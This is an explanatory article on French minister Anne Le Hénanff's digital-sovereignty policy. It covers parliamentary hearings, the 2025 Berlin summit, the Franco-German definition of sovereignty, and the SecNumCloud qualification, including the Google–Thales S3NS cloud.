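# Anne Le Hénanff on digital sovereignty and the November 2025 Franco-German summit

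## What Le Hénanff means by digital sovereignty

Anne Le Hénanff is a French politician of the centre-right party Horizons. Since 12 October 2025 she has been minister delegate for artificial intelligence and digital affairs, under the economy and finance minister, Roland Lescure. Voters in Morbihan, in southern Brittany, first elected her to the National Assembly in 2022. As a deputy she worked on defence, cybersecurity and the 2024 law on securing and regulating the digital space (SREN). She still held her post on 4 November 2026, when she appeared before a Senate committee. According to Public Sénat's *Sécurité, emploi* (2026), she defended a French "third way" in AI there that would avoid dependence on American and Chinese models.

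Digital sovereignty usually means the ability of a country or of Europe to choose and control the digital technology it relies on. Le Hénanff calls it the guiding thread of her work. She explained it at greatest length in two hearings at the National Assembly. The first was before the economic affairs committee on 13 January 2026 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 41*, 2026). In the second, on 20 May, she testified under oath to a committee of inquiry into France's digital dependencies, alongside David Amiel, the minister for public action and accounts (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 46*, 2026).

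### Cloud services and foreign law

Much of the argument is about cloud services, which are computing power, storage and software that customers rent over the internet from a provider's data centres. The largest providers are Amazon, Microsoft and Google, often called hyperscalers. Renting gives the provider a continuing hold over a company, which needs the provider's machines every working day and stores its data on them. A company that bought a program outright could keep using it whatever happened to the seller.

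Those providers are also subject to the law of their home country. Extraterritorial law is a state's law that binds its companies abroad, and the standard example is the US CLOUD Act of 2018. Under the Act, US authorities with a valid legal order, such as a warrant, can require a provider under US jurisdiction to hand over data it holds or controls, wherever the data is stored. If a hospital in Lyon keeps its files in a data centre near Paris run by a large US cloud provider, American investigators can send their order to the company without going through a French court. The provider may contest the order before an American judge.

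### Three requirements

Le Hénanff told the inquiry in May that sovereignty has three requirements. A country must know which foreign technological components it depends on, in which sectors and for which uses. It must build French and European alternatives to some of them. And it must defend its values and enforce its rules, so that employees, consumers and children are protected and companies compete on equal terms.

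On supply, she said the difficulty was growth. By her count, France has more than 18,000 start-ups, but they struggle to raise 100, 200 or 300 million euros. Investors from outside Europe then step in, when a company is deciding where to locate and how to expand. She gave the example of Sekoia, a French cybersecurity company whose head feared that he would not find more than 100 million euros in France or even in Europe. American investors were interested, and she left open whether he should refuse their money or take it and build a possible world leader. The question is hard for her because either choice means giving up something she wants.

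Her other instrument is demand. She said start-ups need orders above all, and she put public purchases of digital products and services at about 4.3 billion euros, compared with about 47 billion for the companies of the CAC 40, the main Paris share index. By those figures, the state can give a supplier its first contracts but cannot support a whole industry.

Le Hénanff's definition of digital sovereignty includes defending values, which extends it well beyond the supply of technology. Under this heading she includes a minimum age of 15 for social networks and the fight against manipulated information at election time. Europe can enforce such rules on a platform it does not own, as it did when the European Commission fined X 120 million euros, and a European platform could break them. Successful regulation is therefore poor evidence that Europe depends less on foreign technology.

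None of this requires France to make everything itself. Le Hénanff said in January that control means to "choose, qualify, secure and steer". Sophie-Laurence Roy, a deputy of the far-right National Rally, took the opposite view in May, telling her that any supplier not wholly French in ownership and technology exposes the country to American or Chinese law. Le Hénanff replied on economic grounds that French start-ups need customers in Germany, Spain and sometimes the United States, and that companies confined to the French market would die. On the legal risk, she cited SecNumCloud, the French cybersecurity agency's qualification for cloud services, as a protection against extraterritorial law.

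Isabelle Rauch, a deputy from Le Hénanff's own party, remarked during the hearing that neither minister had actually defined sovereignty. Amiel then offered a definition from political philosophy: the capacity to give oneself one's own law. He added that this is not autarky, and he named the things that could take the capacity away:

- foreign law that reaches French data;
- a "kill switch", meaning the sudden interruption of a service;
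- a sudden price rise for a technology the country cannot do without.

He said a supplier may be reassuring on one of these risks and worrying on another. His version is more useful for judging a particular contract, because a buyer can ask each supplier about each risk. It also shows the limits of judging suppliers by nationality. A European company is less exposed to American orders, but it can raise its prices just as abruptly once its customers have no alternative. Le Hénanff's three requirements are closer to a programme of work, and she answered Rauch's question by going through them again.

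The prime minister's circular of 5 February 2026 on public digital purchasing, which Le Hénanff's ministry helped draft, defines sovereignty as a nation's capacity to act autonomously in its strategic fields by mastering its technological dependencies, according to the Assemblée nationale's record of another inquiry hearing. This definition allows some dependencies to remain.

### The argument for reducing dependence

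Le Hénanff first argues that digital networks have become as strategic as energy. In January she compared telecommunications, data centres, computing capacity and cloud infrastructure with energy and transport, because the economy and public services run on them. In May she added that digital companies take a growing share of the value created in every other industry, and that the move to the cloud puts ever more data into circulation. The comparison with energy is strongest for a sudden loss of supply, and may even understate that risk, because a state cannot store a cloud service the way it can store months of oil.

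She then argues that a nation that doesn't control these foundations risks lasting and "sometimes irreversible" dependence. The Cour des comptes, France's public audit court, told the same inquiry how such dependence develops. According to the Assemblée nationale's record of the hearing, it said that ready-made software is tested, quick to install and affordable at first, but switching to another product later is slow and costly, so the customer depends on the publisher regardless of the contract terms.

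This is more irreversible in some areas than in others. Amiel reported that more than 200,000 public employees now use Visio, the state's own video-meeting tool, and that it will be the only authorised one by 2027. Databases are harder to replace. Ugap, the central public purchasing body, will stop selling Oracle's software on its dedicated contract but will still allow renewals, because some migrations are very demanding.

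The next premise is political. Le Hénanff told the inquiry that the Atlantic relationship "is degraded and can no longer be taken for granted", even for the EU states that value it most. Amiel pointed to US sanctions against a judge of the International Criminal Court. The inquiry's chairman, Philippe Latombe, said that an American representative called the EU's planned technology package a reason to raise tariffs. Le Hénanff declined to comment on threats and said that France has nothing against any country. A month later, after a US restriction suspended Anthropic's AI models, she argued on the radio that the suspension would help Europe reduce its dependence, according to RTL's *L'IA ce n'est pas le Far West* (2026).

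The argument depends less on this premise than the heated debate about it suggests. A customer who cannot leave a supplier is exposed to price rises even when governments are on excellent terms. The worsening relationship makes it more likely that services will be cut off, or that Washington will use the dependence as leverage in some other dispute.

She concludes from all this that the state must measure dependence and reduce it. Her position is weakest on cost. Cyrielle Chatelain, the Green deputy who was the inquiry's rapporteur, reported that members of Cigref, an association of large French companies and public bodies that use digital technology, saw little appeal in changing a tool to reduce a dependence if productivity didn't improve. Their reluctance is understandable, because the company pays for the change while much of the benefit goes to the country as a whole. Chatelain asked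 twice what would redirect private orders. Le Hénanff named only one instrument aimed at them, "Je choisis la French Tech", a programme that brings large companies together with start-ups.

### The 80% and the €264 billion

At the May hearing, Amiel said that 80% of what European companies and administrations spend on cloud services and software goes to American companies. Latombe, citing Cigref, said that about 264 billion euros a year leave Europe for the United States. Amiel gave no source, but both figures match an estimate that the consultancy Asterès made for Cigref in 2025, so they should count as one piece of evidence. If 264 billion is 80% of the total, Europe spends about 330 billion euros a year on these products.

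The estimate covers purchases from US companies. Those companies pay staff and run data centres in Europe, so the amount that crosses the Atlantic must be smaller than the amount invoiced. Latombe thought the true loss was larger because personal and industrial data also leave Europe, but he gave no figure for it.

How companies are classified can skew such estimates the other way. Amiel also told the inquiry that 54% of the software the state and local authorities bought through Ugap in 2025 came from French or European publishers. Chatelain objected that Asterès, which produced both this figure and the Europe-wide estimate, had counted VMware, an American company, as European because of its Irish seat. If the Europe-wide estimate used the same rule, it understates the American share.

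The 80% figure also changes meaning when it is repeated. A post by wilk (2026) on a French free-software forum, *Dévoilement de 6 mois d'enquête sur le numérique*, says that 80% of "our" digital spending goes to the American technology giants, which is a much broader claim. A comment under the post quotes a narrower figure from the inquiry's own summary, which says that the central state spends 361 million euros on software, of which 268 million, or 74%, goes to suppliers from outside Europe. Amiel puts the share at about 90% for office software, with most of it going to Microsoft.

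### Fields where France may never be sovereign

Le Hénanff conceded under oath that in some fields, such as software and microprocessors, France will never be sovereign, or will become so only through a very long and very costly effort. In January, René Pilato, a deputy of the left-wing party La France insoumise, had observed that without Nvidia's chips France would have to buy from Huawei, and so would still be dependent. Le Hénanff replied that she would be lying if she promised independence across the whole sector. The aim is to limit dependence at each link of the chain and, where that is impossible, to protect networks and data.

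This is hard to reconcile with her own premises. If a nation without control of its digital foundations faces lasting dependence, and France will not control its software or its processors, then France should expect lasting dependence. Her argument holds only if sovereignty comes in degrees and the state focuses on reducing the dependencies that would do the most harm. Amiel described the policy in those terms, with health data, identity directories and network components near the top of the list.

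The fallback of protecting data is also incomplete, since it helps against foreign law but does nothing for a country whose chip supplier stops deliveries or doubles its prices. Trouble with a chip supplier at least takes effect slowly, because installed processors keep working and the problem begins with the next order, whereas rented software can stop the same day.

Later policy on chips is consistent with Le Hénanff's concession. The government presented an electronics strategy to 2035 on 1 December 2026, and Lausson (2026), in *Stratégie puces 2035*, describes France as selective. It is betting on chips for less energy-hungry AI, with 550 million euros already announced in May, while a factory in Taiwan still makes the flagship processor. Le Hénanff may have conceded too much on software. Chatelain, in *Les conclusions de 6 mois d'enquête sur nos vulnérabilités numériques*, maintains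 that effective, free and sovereign alternatives already exist and that France lacks the courage to build on them. Visio supports Chatelain's claim for one kind of tool, but the Oracle renewals suggest that switching will not be so easy everywhere.

### "Vassals", and the missing decision

Pilato argued more broadly in January that France has become a vassal. He said that power now belongs to whoever owns the infrastructure, the data and the algorithms, and that everyone else ends up submitting. He cited the Cour des comptes' finding that France was struggling to meet its stated ambition, and said that ministries' use of the state's own "sovereign" clouds had stalled at 5%. Le Hénanff rejected the word "vassal". She said that France has a real ambition to keep its data on its own territory, out of reach of extraterritorial law, and that it supports its own suppliers.

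She did not dispute the 5%. In May, Amiel gave a more favourable figure, saying that sovereign offers made up 62% of public cloud purchases in 2025, but this measures purchases, not use of the state-run clouds. The word appeared again in July, when Theatrum Belli, a French defence site, summed up the inquiry's report as the portrait of a "vassalised" France.

Karim Benbrahim, a Socialist, said that France had missed telecommunications and the internet and might now be missing AI, and that nothing in the minister's opening statement would change that. He asked which structural decision the government was ready to take. Le Hénanff named none in her reply, saying that she lacked the time to answer everything and would do so in writing. She admitted that France lagged in cloud services but said it was trying to catch up, and she claimed it was in a very good position in AI and quantum computing.

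The February circular set a preference for sovereign solutions in state purchasing. On 10 September 2026, she and Amiel signed an agreement with the French software industry. According to numerique.gouv.fr's *Pacte Numérique et IA*, it commits the government to closer dialogue with the industry to speed up the use of sovereign products. The circular comes closest to answering Benbrahim because it changes what officials must do when they buy, but it does not affect private companies' far larger spending.

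Free-market critics also doubt the ministry's results. Messéant (2026), in *Mais à quoi donc sert un ministre chargé de l'IA*, recounts that Le Hénanff asked Mistral's chatbot what "we" had advanced for France. The reply listed 600 AI ambassadors in 20 regions and 35,000 companies reached by an awareness campaign. These figures measure activity, not whether France depends less on foreign suppliers than it did a year earlier.

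### The Observatory of Digital Sovereignty

The Observatory of Digital Sovereignty is supposed to supply that missing measure. Le Hénanff entrusted it to the government's strategy and planning office, the Haut-commissariat à la Stratégie et au Plan, and launched it on 26 January 2026 with the office's head, Clément Beaune. She had told deputies that it would assess, sector by sector, where France is digitally dependent, how far, at what strategic risk, and what it would take to reduce the dependence. Beaune said it would also give public and private buyers tools for their decisions and help steer public policy.

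*Observatoire de la souveraineté numérique*, the report that prepared the observatory's creation, aimed to start a virtuous circle in which companies and public services seek out products that lower their risks. That would partly address the reluctance Chatelain found at Cigref, since buyers who can see a risk have some reason to pay to avoid it.

Its main step so far has been a national questionnaire for private companies on their critical digital uses, their dependencies and how they would cope with a failure. The Haut-commissariat à la Stratégie et au Plan (2026) took answers until 12 June and promised to publish the results after the summer. No results could be found as of early December 2026, so the data needed to meet Le Hénanff's first requirement, knowing the dependencies, are still missing for private companies. For the public sector, by contrast, the state's purchasing directorate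 has drawn a first map, in which 12 of the 15 most critical areas of purchasing are digital.

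## The Berlin summit and the definition of a European digital service

The French government can measure its own dependence, but EU law sets the framework for public contracts. Le Hénanff therefore needs other governments to agree before France can write a European preference into that law, and France turned first to Germany. Such a preference would allow or require public buyers to favour European suppliers.

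At their joint Council of Ministers on 29 August 2025, France and Germany announced a summit on digital sovereignty, according to the German Chancellery's *Starting signal for a more independent Europe*. Agence Europe's *Emmanuel Macron and Friedrich Merz reject any foreign interference* reports that they also adopted an economic agenda promising the European Commission a joint proposal for simplifying EU rules on AI, cybersecurity and data. From the start, they sought both independence from foreign suppliers and lighter EU regulation.

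President Macron and Chancellor Merz spoke in Berlin on 18 November. Attendees included Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology; Karsten Wildberger, the German digital minister; and ministers from 23 member states. More than 900 people took part, according to France and Germany's later note to the other governments, *Summit on European Digital Sovereignty* (Council of the European Union, 2025).

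### What the participants promised

The declaration that all the member states adopted came from Austria. In the Council of the European Union's *Declaration for European Digital Sovereignty* (2025), Austria recounted that its government opened the discussion at a meeting in Vienna on 12 September and that the states adopted the text shortly before the summit.

The EU Member States' *Berlin Declaration for European Digital Sovereignty* (2025) describes sovereignty as the ability to act autonomously and choose their own solutions freely. It rejects protectionism and calls self-sufficiency neither realistic nor desirable. It is cautious about purchasing, stating that the signatories' efforts "can also include targeted use of public procurement" to support demand for EU suppliers. It does not mention a European preference and states that it is not legally binding.

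Verfassungsblog's *EU's Digital Sovereignty and the Rights-Based Imperative* (2025) criticised the signatories for leaving out fundamental rights. They do refer repeatedly to democratic values and never to fundamental rights. The difference matters for Le Hénanff because she counts the defence of values as part of sovereignty, and citizens can hardly go to court over a value the way they can over a right.

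France and Germany made their own commitments on simpler rules, digital markets, sensitive data, cloud security and advanced AI, and set up a joint task force. In a joint paper, they asked for the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms, to apply to cloud services, according to heise online's *Sovereignty Summit*. They also requested a 12-month pause on the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, Africa News Agency reported.

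Neither government can enact these measures alone, because the Commission proposes EU legislation and enforces the Digital Markets Act. They do control their own purchasing. Merz said the federal administration would rely more on European digital products and that the state should become an "anchor customer", one whose steady orders a supplier can count on. He left open whether Germany would phase out Microsoft Office.

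Separately, companies pledged to invest more than €12 billion in Europe's digital economy. No government owes any of this money, and the Chancellery gave no schedule or breakdown by company. The entire pledge is less than 5% of the estimated €264 billion that Europeans spend each year on American cloud services and software.

### Capacity and control

The day after the summit, Aline Blankertz (2025) concluded in *At the Sovereignty Summit, Europe Put Start-Ups on Stage* that it had left big tech in control. In her account, speakers kept repeating "first innovate, then regulate" and avoided the trade war. She thought the declaration suited both those who wanted to promote European business and those who wanted no real confrontation with the United States.

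Her verdict fits the contracts, since nothing the governments agreed that day moved an administration off an American service, but it fits competition policy less well. Virkkunen announced at the summit that Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services could face stricter rules, according to an AFP report carried by SpaceDaily, and the Franco-German paper accused some cloud and AI companies of "predatory practices". This is a confrontation, but it is slow and depends on the Commission to follow through.

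More investment would give Europe more capacity, but not necessarily more control. Capacity is what exists on European soil, such as data centres, processors and engineers, while control is the power to decide how the infrastructure runs and who may switch it off. An American company that builds and runs a data centre near Berlin adds to Europe's capacity but keeps control of the site. An investment total like the €12 billion therefore does not show who will control what the money buys.

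Le Hénanff and Chatelain argued in May over how this distinction applies to French data centres. According to the Assemblée nationale, Le Hénanff said that investing in a data centre does not give access to its data, and that one must distinguish the investor from the operator. Chatelain replied that Amazon operates its French centre itself, so the computing power and the value added benefit the Americans. Le Hénanff's distinction works for a fund that only finances a building, but Chatelain's example is what matters for control.

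### Le Hénanff's part in Berlin

The Summit on European Digital Sovereignty's *Programme* (2025) lists Le Hénanff on the first panel, with Wildberger, Virkkunen and Sebastiano Toffaletti of the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies. The panel's subject was the digital omnibus, the Commission's package to simplify EU rules on data and AI, which the organisers presented as a chance to cut red tape.

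Public purchasing came up in a different session, which listed Thomas Courbe, the head of the enterprise directorate at Le Hénanff's ministry. She nevertheless argued for it in Berlin. According to the Assemblée nationale, Stéphane Travert, who chairs its economic affairs committee, reminded her in January that she had presented it there as a lever of digital sovereignty, and added that public purchases make up 15% of European GDP. That figure covers everything from roads to school meals, so digital purchases account for a far smaller share.

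She told the committee that she cares about orders because sovereignty without economic outlets "is only a concept". Macron was blunter in Berlin, urging public bodies to prefer European technology companies because, he argued, China and the United States already favour their own.

### Why she wants a definition first

Le Hénanff attaches most importance to a less visible decision, the agreement between France and Germany to write a common definition of a "European digital service". Public buyers could then favour services that meet the definition. She told deputies in January that it may seem technical but is "founding", and explained in May that nobody can prefer European services without knowing exactly what they are.

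A common definition of a European digital service makes practical sense. A town hall that turns down the cheapest offer has to explain its decision to the losing bidder, and a court has to be able to check it. If every buyer invented its own test, suppliers with large legal departments would challenge the tests one by one. A common definition also gives governments something to negotiate over. Le Hénanff planned to agree on a text with Germany, gather a coalition around it and then persuade the Commission to change the rules.

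But whoever writes the definition decides which companies can benefit, so the dispute over European preference starts with the definition. Two governments can also agree on a definition and still disagree about what to do with it. Le Hénanff acknowledged this difficulty, telling the inquiry that European preference can frighten some states and does not come as naturally to Germany as it does to France.

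### The criteria in two cases

She listed the criteria twice at the May hearing, with slight differences. The first time, she named the company's seat, where it hosts data, and where the staff who operate the service are located. Later she named the seat, the number of employees or contractors in Europe, and the European share of value added. She presented the second list as French proposals that might or might not survive the talks. She gave no thresholds and did not say whether a service would have to meet every criterion.

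Those details matter a great deal in cases such as the Irish subsidiary of an American cloud company or a French software company whose shareholders are mostly American.

| Criterion | Irish subsidiary of a US company | French company with mostly American capital |
|---|---|---|
| Company seat | Passes if the subsidiary's seat counts, fails if the parent's does | Passes |
| Data hosting | Passes if it uses European data centres | Passes if it uses European data centres |
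| Staff in Europe | Passes if it operates the service from Europe | Passes if its teams are in Europe |
| European share of value added | Depends on where the group develops its software and books the profits | Passes if it develops its software in Europe |

The Irish subsidiary could meet all four. Value added is the least predictable, because a group that has moved its intellectual property to Ireland will show high value added there even if engineers in Seattle wrote the software. The subsidiary would then count as European while American investigators could still send an order to its parent. Sophie-Laurence Roy, the National Rally deputy, raised the problem of Irish subsidiaries at the hearing. Le Hénanff replied that France can discipline platforms with an Irish seat only through EU rules, which is true but leaves open whether a buyer should count such a company as European.

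The French company does well on every criterion, and Chatelain objected to this. She pointed out that Le Hénanff had not mentioned capital, and asked whether a service can be sovereign if the company behind it has non-European owners. She said they disagreed on this and asked whether the talks with Germany had made progress on it. Le Hénanff's answer covered European preference and Germany's reluctance, but not capital.

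There are good reasons to leave capital out of the definition. French companies often need American investors for their largest funding rounds, as the head of Sekoia feared he would, and a strict ownership test would take public contracts away from them just as they began to grow. The type of owner also matters, because a single American parent might make a French company hand over a customer's files, which a dozen American funds with small stakes could not easily do.

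Chatelain's objection is strongest when a company has one dominant owner. It also applies to future changes, because shareholders can sell the company or move its headquarters. For sensitive sales, Le Hénanff relies on France's screening of foreign investment, which lets the government refuse a deal or attach conditions. She said the government had no plans to make companies repay their research tax credit if they were later sold to foreign buyers.

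### What France and Germany published in June 2026

Le Hénanff hoped to present the definition of a European digital service at VivaTech, the Paris technology fair, in June 2026. Eight days before the presentation, Newman (2026), in *France, Germany set to unveil joint ‘European digital service’ criteria*, still expected that definition. On 17 June, Le Hénanff and Wildberger instead published a joint definition of digital sovereignty. The German digital ministry reproduced the text in *Deutschland und Frankreich präsentieren gemeinsame Definition von digitaler Souveränität* (BMDS, 2026).

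The two governments divide sovereignty into six dimensions:

- the ability to enforce one's own rules;
- the ability to design and use technology;
- the creation of economic value in Europe;
- the protection of data;
- the ease of changing supplier;
- the resilience of infrastructure.

The paper includes several of the French criteria, such as the location of employees, research and operational control. They serve as indicators, still without thresholds, and strength in one dimension can make up for weakness in another, depending on the context. The paper therefore does not give buyers a yes-or-no answer on whether a service is European. The governments also wrote that it is not legally binding, sets no conditions for private purchasing and does not oblige any state to spend money.

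The paper improves on the May criteria in the Irish case. The relevant seat is that of the top holding company, so the subsidiary of a Seattle group fails. It can still qualify in two ways. Under certain conditions, a buyer may accept a provider from a "trusted international partner state". The governments did not list these states but described them as countries that respect human rights, democratic principles, the rule of law and basic standards of data protection. Alternatively, the provider can offset its foreign parent with good results in other dimensions.

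Chatelain got about half of what she wanted on capital. The criteria include transparency about ownership percentages, down through the chain of subcontractors, but do not cap them. A French company owned by one American corporation fails the test, because that corporation is presumably the top holding company. A company owned jointly by several American funds passes, though the buyer at least knows who they are.

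Le Hénanff called the paper an "important step". Le Monde Informatique's *Le couple franco-allemand s'accorde sur la souveraineté numérique* described the passage on trusted partners as a major concession to the German approach, and noted that Germany had recently made a deal with Amazon for a cloud isolated from the rest of Amazon's network. The concession is more notable because the United States had suspended access to Anthropic's latest models only the week before, as Davies (2026) pointed out in *France and Germany call for European AI sovereignty at VivaTech*.

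The German internet industry association eco (2026) welcomed the criteria but opposed blanket rules on country of origin, saying that providers should be judged on whether they meet specific requirements. Taken strictly, this position would rule out any European preference, because such a preference is a rule about origin.

### The Cloud and AI Development Act and procurement law

The Commission presented its technology sovereignty package on 3 June, before VivaTech, according to Xinhua's *La souveraineté numérique européenne* (2026). The package includes the draft Cloud and AI Development Act, the law Le Hénanff most wanted to influence. She hopes to introduce European preference into it if enough other countries agree. The joint paper came too late to influence the Commission's draft, but it could influence the negotiations.

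The act would create four levels of sovereignty for cloud and AI services in the public sector. According to *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen and Commissioner Jørgensen*, providers would show which level they reach based on criteria such as the location of infrastructure, control of the software supply chain and cybersecurity. A ministry could use this scale to see how sovereign a service is, but it would have to choose from the upper levels only if a further rule required it.

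The member states and the European Parliament must agree on the act before it becomes law. On 17 July, the Franco-German Ministerial Council (2026) still called the EU negotiations "upcoming". France and Germany promised to work together in them, with a common understanding of sovereignty that preserves open markets. The digital chapter of their conclusions does not mention European preference, which suggests that Le Hénanff has persuaded Germany to adopt her vocabulary more than the preference she proposes.

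The evidence that Washington threatened higher tariffs over the package is Latombe's account at the May hearing. He also said that the Commission had postponed the package for the third time after stormy talks with a US representative, and that he expected nothing before 15 June. The Commission published it before then, so the threat, if Washington made it, did not prevent publication. The threat could still affect how far member states are willing to go in the negotiations.

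Procurement law matters more in the long run because it covers public contracts of every kind. Le Hénanff told deputies in January that the revision of the EU directives was due in 2026 and that the Franco-German working groups had to produce legally solid definitions in time for it. The two governments did not mention the revision in the digital chapter of their July conclusions.

Trade law would constrain even a favourable revision. The EU and the United States both belong to the World Trade Organization's Government Procurement Agreement. For the contracts it covers, governments may not treat a locally established supplier worse because it is foreign-owned, and the top-holding test comes very close to doing this to the Irish subsidiary. The agreement has exceptions for essential security, so a preference is easier to defend for police files than for a town's payroll software. France and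 Germany accepted the constraint in June, when they wrote that enforcement of their conditions must respect the EU's trade commitments.

### Easing EU rules

Le Hénanff also wants to simplify the rules for European companies. She told the inquiry she was pleased with the agreement to delay the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, a category that includes software for screening job applicants. She said French and European companies had been waiting for the delay. France and Germany had asked for such a delay in Berlin.

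Le Hénanff was more reserved about changing the definition of personal data. The Commission wants the change so that companies can more easily use pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names. She objected that such data can still cause problems if someone steals it or combines it with other files. A list of hospital visits without names still contains dates, postcodes and diagnoses, which may be enough to identify a patient when combined with a second file. She said that France had expressed reservations but had not settled its position. She did not know that the Senate had already adopted a resolution against the change.

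Chatelain also objected that the package would widen "legitimate interest", a legal ground for using personal data without consent, to cover AI training. Latombe also objected that merging the cookie rules with the General Data Protection Regulation would pass cookie cases, and the fines, to Ireland. By Le Hénanff's figures, the French data protection authority has imposed €750 million in fines since 2022, and the government wants to spend future proceeds on cybersecurity.

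These objections are awkward for a minister who wants to reduce dependence. A broader right to use personal data most benefits the companies that already hold the most data, many of which are American. The delay to the AI Act also helps every provider, wherever it is based. The best argument for her position is that compliance is a heavier burden for small companies, and Europe has many of them. A firm with 20 employees may need much the same legal advice as one with 20,000. But this argument supports exemptions for small firms better than it supports a looser definition of personal data for everyone.

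In July, France and Germany called for more ambition in the remaining talks on the digital omnibus while "maintaining relevant standards", which they did not specify. They also set up a high-level working group to conclude the talks quickly.

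## Which cloud services count as sovereign

While the member states negotiate European levels of cloud sovereignty, France already has a pass-or-fail test. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, awards the SecNumCloud qualification to individual services, so a company can sell a qualified service alongside an unqualified one. According to ANSSI's *Pourquoi et comment être qualifié SecNumCloud ?*, an agency-approved centre assesses each service. Providers can apply for any type of cloud service, from raw computing capacity to finished software.

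Le Hénanff described three tests to deputies in January 2026, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Audition de Mme Anne Le Hénanff* (2026). The technical test checks whether the service can withstand a cyberattack, the operational test measures the risk of unauthorized access, and the legal test establishes which country's law applies to the data. Together they cover about 1,200 points. By then, 14 offers had passed, including services from OVH, Orange and Cloud Temple, and others were under assessment.

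ANSSI added most of the legal criteria in March 2022, in version 3.2 of its requirements, *Prestataires de services d'informatique en nuage (SecNumCloud)* (2022). The provider must have its seat in the EU. A single shareholder from outside the EU may hold no more than 24% of its capital, and all such shareholders together no more than 39%. On capital, the French test is much closer to what Chatelain wants than the Franco-German definition of June is, since that definition only requires transparency.

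Vincent Strubel, ANSSI's director general, told the inquiry on 30 April that a SecNumCloud operator must be European because encryption does not solve the problem of foreign law (Assemblée nationale, *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Vincent Strubel*, 2026). A cloud service has to decrypt files to work on them, so the key is in the cloud with the data and the provider can reach both. SecNumCloud relies on the operator to protect customers from everyone else, but it does not protect them from the operator itself.

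Strubel also argued that protection from foreign law cannot come in degrees. Under a points system, a service can earn a good overall score even if foreign authorities can obtain its data. The Franco-German definition has this weakness. Strubel would use a certificate for the legal risk and a score for how much a service depends on its suppliers.

### What public bodies must do

Article 31 of the SREN law, which Le Hénanff worked on as a deputy, applies when ministries, state agencies and certain public interest groups entrust particularly sensitive data to a private cloud provider. The provider must meet the SecNumCloud criteria, including those on non-European law, as Le Hénanff's ministry confirmed in March in its written answer to Duby-Muller in *Choix d'un cloud souverain pour les entreprises publiques stratégiques*. Data counts as particularly sensitive if the law protects its secrecy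 or the state needs it for essential tasks, and if a breach could endanger public order, safety, health, life or intellectual property.

The obligation to use a trusted cloud doesn't affect ministries that keep their files on their own servers. For less sensitive data, officials can still choose an American provider. The ministry told Le Gall, in *Dépendance de l'État français aux GAFAM pour les services cloud*, that a trusted cloud is required only in the cases set out in the law. Local authorities are also exempt, though the Senate has adopted a bill to include them, which Latombe examined for the National Assembly in *Proposition de loi relative à la sécurisation des marchés publics numériques*.

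The article also took a long time to come into force. According to Assemblée nationale records, the government first planned to publish the decree in November 2024. In January, Aurélien Lopez-Liguori, a National Rally deputy, reminded Le Hénanff that she had been impatient for the decree before she joined the government. It took effect on 17 April 2026 and names six public interest groups, including the digital health agency, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Decree No. 2026-272 on sensitive data protection in cloud services* (2026).

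The prime minister's circular of 5 February 2026 applies to the state's digital purchasing in general. Amiel explained its order of priority in May, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Audition commune, ouverte à la presse, de M. David Amiel* (2026). Officials must first look for a tool they can share with other administrations. If there is none, they buy one, preferably a sovereign product, and they build their own only as a last resort. They must include sovereignty and security criteria in their purchasing procedures. The state's digital directorate, Dinum, must approve software purchases above €2 million.

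A preference gives officials more discretion than article 31 does, because they also weigh performance and cost. The two ministers draw different lessons from the circular. Le Hénanff summed it up by asking why the state should make what the market already sells. Amiel stressed the need to bring technical skills back into the administration, and his best example, Visio, is a tool the state runs itself.

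### The argument for accepting American technology

Le Hénanff's case for accepting foreign technology and money starts from the risk that a foreign authority will obtain French data through a company it can compel. If a European company operates the service and keeps its technology supplier and investors away from the data, the authority can't get the data by ordering the supplier or investors to hand it over. The service can then be sovereign even if its software comes from California or an American fund owns its building.

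The argument is sound for the risk it addresses. Strubel supports it by comparing cloud services with 5G, where the equipment supplier has to work directly on the network, so the state's only option is to exclude suppliers it does not trust. A European cloud operator can run foreign technology without giving the supplier access.

But Le Hénanff did not keep to this argument throughout the January hearing. When Chatelain asked about foreign investment in data centres, Le Hénanff replied that sovereignty depends on the technology inside the machine, and that this technology "is indeed French". By that standard, neither a cloud service running on Google's software nor an AI data centre full of Nvidia chips would count as sovereign. Her argument about foreign law is stronger, and the four cases below test it.

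### S3NS and Google's updates

S3NS is a joint venture between Google and the French defence and electronics group Thales. It sells an equivalent of Google Cloud and employs nearly 200 people in France, according to Thales' *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification*. ANSSI granted its main offer SecNumCloud qualification in December 2025. The first customers included companies in insurance, manufacturing, healthcare and finance, according to Thales' *S3NS announces SecNumCloud qualification for PREMI3NS, its trusted cloud offering*.

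Lopez-Liguori told Le Hénanff in January that France was becoming an American digital colony. He argued that ANSSI had decided that storing sensitive data with Google posed no problem, and asked what its SecNumCloud label was worth. She answered that she preferred data centres in France with the label to centres abroad or without it. She saw no cause for concern about security or sovereignty because Thales owns 95% of S3NS.

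Her answer addresses the legal risk. Lopez-Liguori spoke as if Google held the data, but S3NS operates the service and Google has no access to it. His complaint is more persuasive about technology, because Thales's 95% stake gives it control of the company but not of the software Google writes.

Strubel described this dependence more precisely than Le Hénanff. French staff at S3NS can read Google's source code, and they can inspect and test every update before installing it. He admitted that reading code does not reveal every flaw, but said that Google's updates at S3NS get far closer scrutiny than Microsoft's, which French administrations install almost automatically.

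Strubel also rejected the idea that S3NS is a special case. All the qualified offers use some non-European technology, such as operating systems, databases or the software that divides one machine among several customers. The suppliers have no part in daily operations, so they cannot switch the service off, but they can stop sending updates. The service would then keep running but become steadily easier to break into. Strubel said a long interruption in updates would be a major problem for any cloud model. By his figures, software makers and researchers disclose about 50,000 vulnerabilities a year, and attackers exploit a third of them on the day of publication.

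When Chatelain asked how long a service could last in that state, Strubel gave no duration but said the situation would quickly become untenable if Europe as a whole lost its updates. SecNumCloud thus makes a cut-off gradual rather than sudden, which gives customers time to move. It offers less protection against changes in licence prices. Strubel warned that a customer with a single supplier has to accept its price changes, and S3NS can hardly replace Google because the service it sells is a copy of Google Cloud.

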